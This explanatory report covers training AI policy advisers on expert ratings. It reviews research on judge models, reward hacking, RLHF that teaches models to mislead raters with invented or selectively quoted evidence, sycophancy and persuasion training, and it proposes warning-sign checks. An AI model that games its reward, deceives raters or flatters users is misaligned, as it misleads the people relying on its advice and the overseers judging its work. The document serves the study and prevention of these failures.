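The closest experiment to training on ratings of strategic advice is in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026 by the group behind LMCA. The researchers trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict an expert's ratings of critiques. AI models taking the LMCA test usually write out their reasoning and give a rating several times, and the researchers average the ratings. This takes a lot of computation, and teaching a model to reason this way would require experts to write out their own reasoning, which takes much longer than giving a score. The researchers instead had Qwen answer immediately with one digit from 0 to 9. Qwen assigns a probability to each digit, and they used the probability-weighted average of the digits as its rating.

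For each critique, training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. An expert rating equivalent to 6 made 6 the most likely digit, with 5 and 7 close behind. Training on the average alone would have allowed absurd solutions, such as reaching a middling rating by giving half the probability to 0 and half to 9. The bell curve also penalises near misses only lightly, which is sensible because the expert's ratings are uncertain.

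The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. In all five, the trained model's ranking of the test critiques was closer to the expert's than the original Qwen's was. It closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that reasoned at length, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the five divisions, the researchers also tried twelve passes through the training data instead of three. The ranking error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used 262 critiques instead of 343.

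Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert rated 58 AI-written critiques 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained version scored none that high. For 42 equally weak critiques by people, the share scored that high fell from 10% to zero. Qwen may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. Another possible explanation is that AI judges had filtered LMCA's AI-written critiques, so the weak ones that remained were ones that AI judges tend to overrate.

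The researchers reworded the critiques to test whether the trained model had learned only style, and the model kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions, but with twelve passes its error was 0.055, almost the same as in English. The model therefore doesn't depend on particular English phrases. But rewording and translation leave a critique's conclusion unchanged, so these tests can't show whether the model has learned Cooper's opinions. Scoring the memos from the crossed test would be an easy way to check.

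The researchers did not train a model to write arguments that this judge would score highly. They call that a natural next step and expect a major problem with *reward hacking*, where a model earns high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. No published work appears to have done this by early December 2026. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to compare models before and after other training, not as a source of reward.

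### High scores without better answers

Studies of other judges suggest what might happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the design that Aouad and colleagues later adapted, with a large reward model in place of human raters and small ones trained on its choices. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, it followed

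$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the distance the answers have moved from the original model's behaviour (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

Independent random error with a bell-curve distribution can't explain the fall on its own. With such error, harder selection in the best-of-16 example always finds sounder memos, though they improve less than their scores suggest. One possible cause is that optimisation reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its predictions are unreliable. Gao and colleagues got better results with larger reward models and more data, and found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. That threshold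 probably doesn't hold for today's models, since the LMCA judge improved with a few hundred critiques.

Newer judges can fail in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one strong AI model as the standard and trained smaller judges to copy its scores. On a fixed test set, the best judge that scored without reasoning first had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.88 with the standard, far higher than any agreement among the psychiatrists. Yet every language model trained against judges of this kind ended up reward hacking severely, getting nearly perfect scores from its own judge while its scores from the standard fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Adding detailed rubrics or a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it.

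Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed much better, because some models trained against them also got high scores from the standard judge. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the standard judge as well. The same trick worked on a different AI judge in a popular public test. A developer can't rely on a second AI judge to detect reward hacking, so someone has to read the answers.

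The models in this study were fairly small, and results may differ for larger ones. But the LMCA judge gives its rating without reasoning, as did the judges that failed most obviously in the study. Its accuracy on a fixed set of critiques is weak evidence that a developer could safely train an adviser against it.

### Models that learn to convince their raters

Training can exploit people's weaknesses too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings through a reward model. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the text. In the other task, programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The training reward for that task was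 a simple automatic check that imitated how people test programs.

Training made people approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it hardly made the work more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
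| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and they contradicted themselves less often. Evaluators worked at least as hard as before, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. The cause therefore seems to be the flawed reward rather than this kind of training in general.

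The models were small and are now old, and experts rating policy memos would have more than three minutes. But they would also have more to check, including the text of the bill and claims about an agency that doesn't exist yet. An expert who reads a memo for half an hour without opening the bill could be misled about what the bill covers as easily as someone with three minutes.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar effect in a simulated shop where an AI assistant helped users choose products. Training for immediate user satisfaction made the assistant much more likely to claim that a product had the feature a user wanted. The rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the feature was missing. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's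 beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and concluded that training had weakened the link between its beliefs and its claims more than it had confused the model about the facts. An adviser trained this way might tell the legislator, without any basis, that the agency will find dangerous abilities.

Rewarding persuasion alone has an even clearer effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), one small model's average effect on a stubborn simulated listener's beliefs rose from 0.49 to 0.86 during training. In one set of tests with such listeners, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

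OpenAI withdrew a public update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Cooper and colleagues suggest that training a model to please users can worsen its judgment of arguments, and that safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explained when training makes a model agree with its users more. They proved that even with unlimited data, a reward model learns raters' average preference for agreement. They then took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly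 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

A developer can run this kind of test before any training by comparing the reward model's scores for equally sound memos with familiar and unfamiliar conclusions. The result is reliable only if the memos are well matched, because a reward model may rightly prefer one memo for some other reason.

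Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with the user's mistake. This has a serious weakness for strategic advice, because the penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, and nobody knows whether release approval is the wrong policy. If the bill is a good idea, penalising memos that support it would make the adviser worse.

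They also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers. A developer could avoid this by having different people write the questions and rate the memos.

### Errors that reviewers share

Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training a model on human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The model learns to avoid errors that reviewers catch, because those errors lower an answer's score, but the training doesn't discourage errors that reviewers miss.

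In an invented example, a model's memos contain 100 errors, of which raters catch 70. Training removes nine tenths of the errors they catch and none of the others. The total falls to 37, but raters now miss 81% of the remaining errors, up from 30%. Someone who judged progress by the errors raters find would see a fall from 70 to 7 and might trust the model far too much. If missed errors make memos more persuasive, training adds more of them. For example, a memo that wrongly describes free downloads as covered makes a stronger case for the bill.

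Adding more reviewers of the same kind, or more memos, won't help much. Models trained against the same reward model inherit the same biases, so ten memos concluding that an approval agency would work are not ten independent pieces of evidence, though a legislator might treat them that way. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about research papers that share a hidden assumption.

The concern in AI safety research is that an undetected error could lead a company to release a dangerous system. For policy memos, the argument applies mainly to the recommendation and much less to points a lawyer can check against the bill.

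They see two ways forward, both with unsolved problems. A developer could train a model on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, for instance from forecasting how regulators behave to recommending a law. It would be hard to tell whether the skill had carried over, because someone would have to judge the recommendations. The other way is to divide a difficult judgment into easier ones, or to have AI systems criticise each other's work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress with debate between models when an AI supplies the feedback. But in one of its experiments, a model trained to convince an AI judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. With policy advice, someone must also combine the separate judgments, which often depend on the same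 assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't. A developer could have generalists rate memos about existing laws, train a model on their ratings, and then ask lawyers to count the legal errors in the model's memos from before and after training. If the generalists' scores rise but the number of errors stays the same, training on specialists' ratings may also raise scores without reducing errors on questions that nobody can check.

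### Four ways to train on split ratings

Experts also disagree for reasons other than error, as the psychiatrists' different priorities showed. Suppose half the experts would accept a year's delay in exchange for safer releases and half wouldn't. The adviser writes three equally accurate memos, and the two groups give them these hypothetical average scores.

| Memo | Experts who accept the delay | Experts who don't | Average of all |
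|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends voting for the bill | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Recommends voting against it | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Lists considerations and recommends nothing | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

**Averaging** the ratings rewards the third memo, so the adviser learns to be vague even though neither group rates that memo highly. If 60% of the experts accepted the delay, the first memo would have the highest average, 3.8. The legislator would then get a firm recommendation with no sign that 40% of the experts thought it was poor advice.

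**Predicting the spread** of ratings preserves information about how much experts disagree. The LMCA judge already gives a probability for every digit, so a developer could train it on the ratings of several experts instead of a bell curve around one expert's rating. For the first memo, such a judge would predict about as many 5s as 2s. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* describes earlier work that predicted how subjective a rating is, to help decide how far to trust the majority. The developer still has to decide how to use the prediction. Subtracting points for a wide spread would favour the vague memo even more. Having the adviser tell the legislator that experts are split over the delay would be more useful.

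**Separate reward models for each school of thought** would produce two advisers, one recommending the bill and the other opposing it. The legislator would see the best case for each side and could choose based on how much delay she accepts. But each reward model would learn from only half the ratings and could reward bad arguments that its own school likes. The developer also needs to know who gave each rating, and only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets in the same review included individual ratings.

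**Withholding reward where experts split** means scoring only the parts they agree on, such as the description of the bill. The adviser would become more accurate about those parts, but its recommendation would stay close to the original model's, which may already lean towards one side.

A fourth memo might do better under several of these methods. It would recommend the bill if the legislator accepts a year's delay, recommend rejecting it otherwise, and explain the drawbacks of each choice. If both groups gave it 4.5, it would rank first both by average score and by the lower of the two groups' scores. But it can rank first only if the adviser sometimes writes such memos and the rubric lets raters give a conditional recommendation full credit. It seems best to average the scores for facts and reasoning, where a correct answer exists, and to reward recommendations that state what they depend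 on.

Another precaution is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract points where the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. These methods help when the models disagree because they have too little data. Neither they nor the methods above can correct a mistake that all the experts share.

### Warning signs during training

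A developer should save copies of the adviser throughout training and compare their memos on the same bills. Raters shouldn't know which copy wrote which memo.

| Warning sign | How to check | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but outside experts' scores stay flat or fall | Have experts who supplied no training labels rate memos slowly, with the bill in front of them | The adviser is exploiting the reward model |
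| Ordinary raters accept more flawed memos | Give them memos in which a lawyer has already found an error | The adviser is learning to convince them |
| More claims lack support | Trace a random sample of claims to their sources | Raters reward confidence without checking |
| Recommendations shift towards what raters favour, with no new arguments | Track the share of memos supporting each side, and rerun the matched-memo test | Raters' opinions have entered the reward |
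| Memos become more alike, or recommendations vaguer | Compare memos on different bills, and count those that recommend nothing | The adviser has found a safe formula |

For the second check, a developer needs about 80 flawed memos from each stage of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of flawed memos that raters accept.

If outside experts' scores start to fall, the developer should return to the last copy saved before the fall and collect new ratings of the adviser's latest memos, because the reward model wasn't trained on memos of that kind. If raters are accepting more errors, new ratings from the same people under the same conditions would train the adviser to mislead them better. The raters need the lawyer's notes, more time or different colleagues before they rate anything else.
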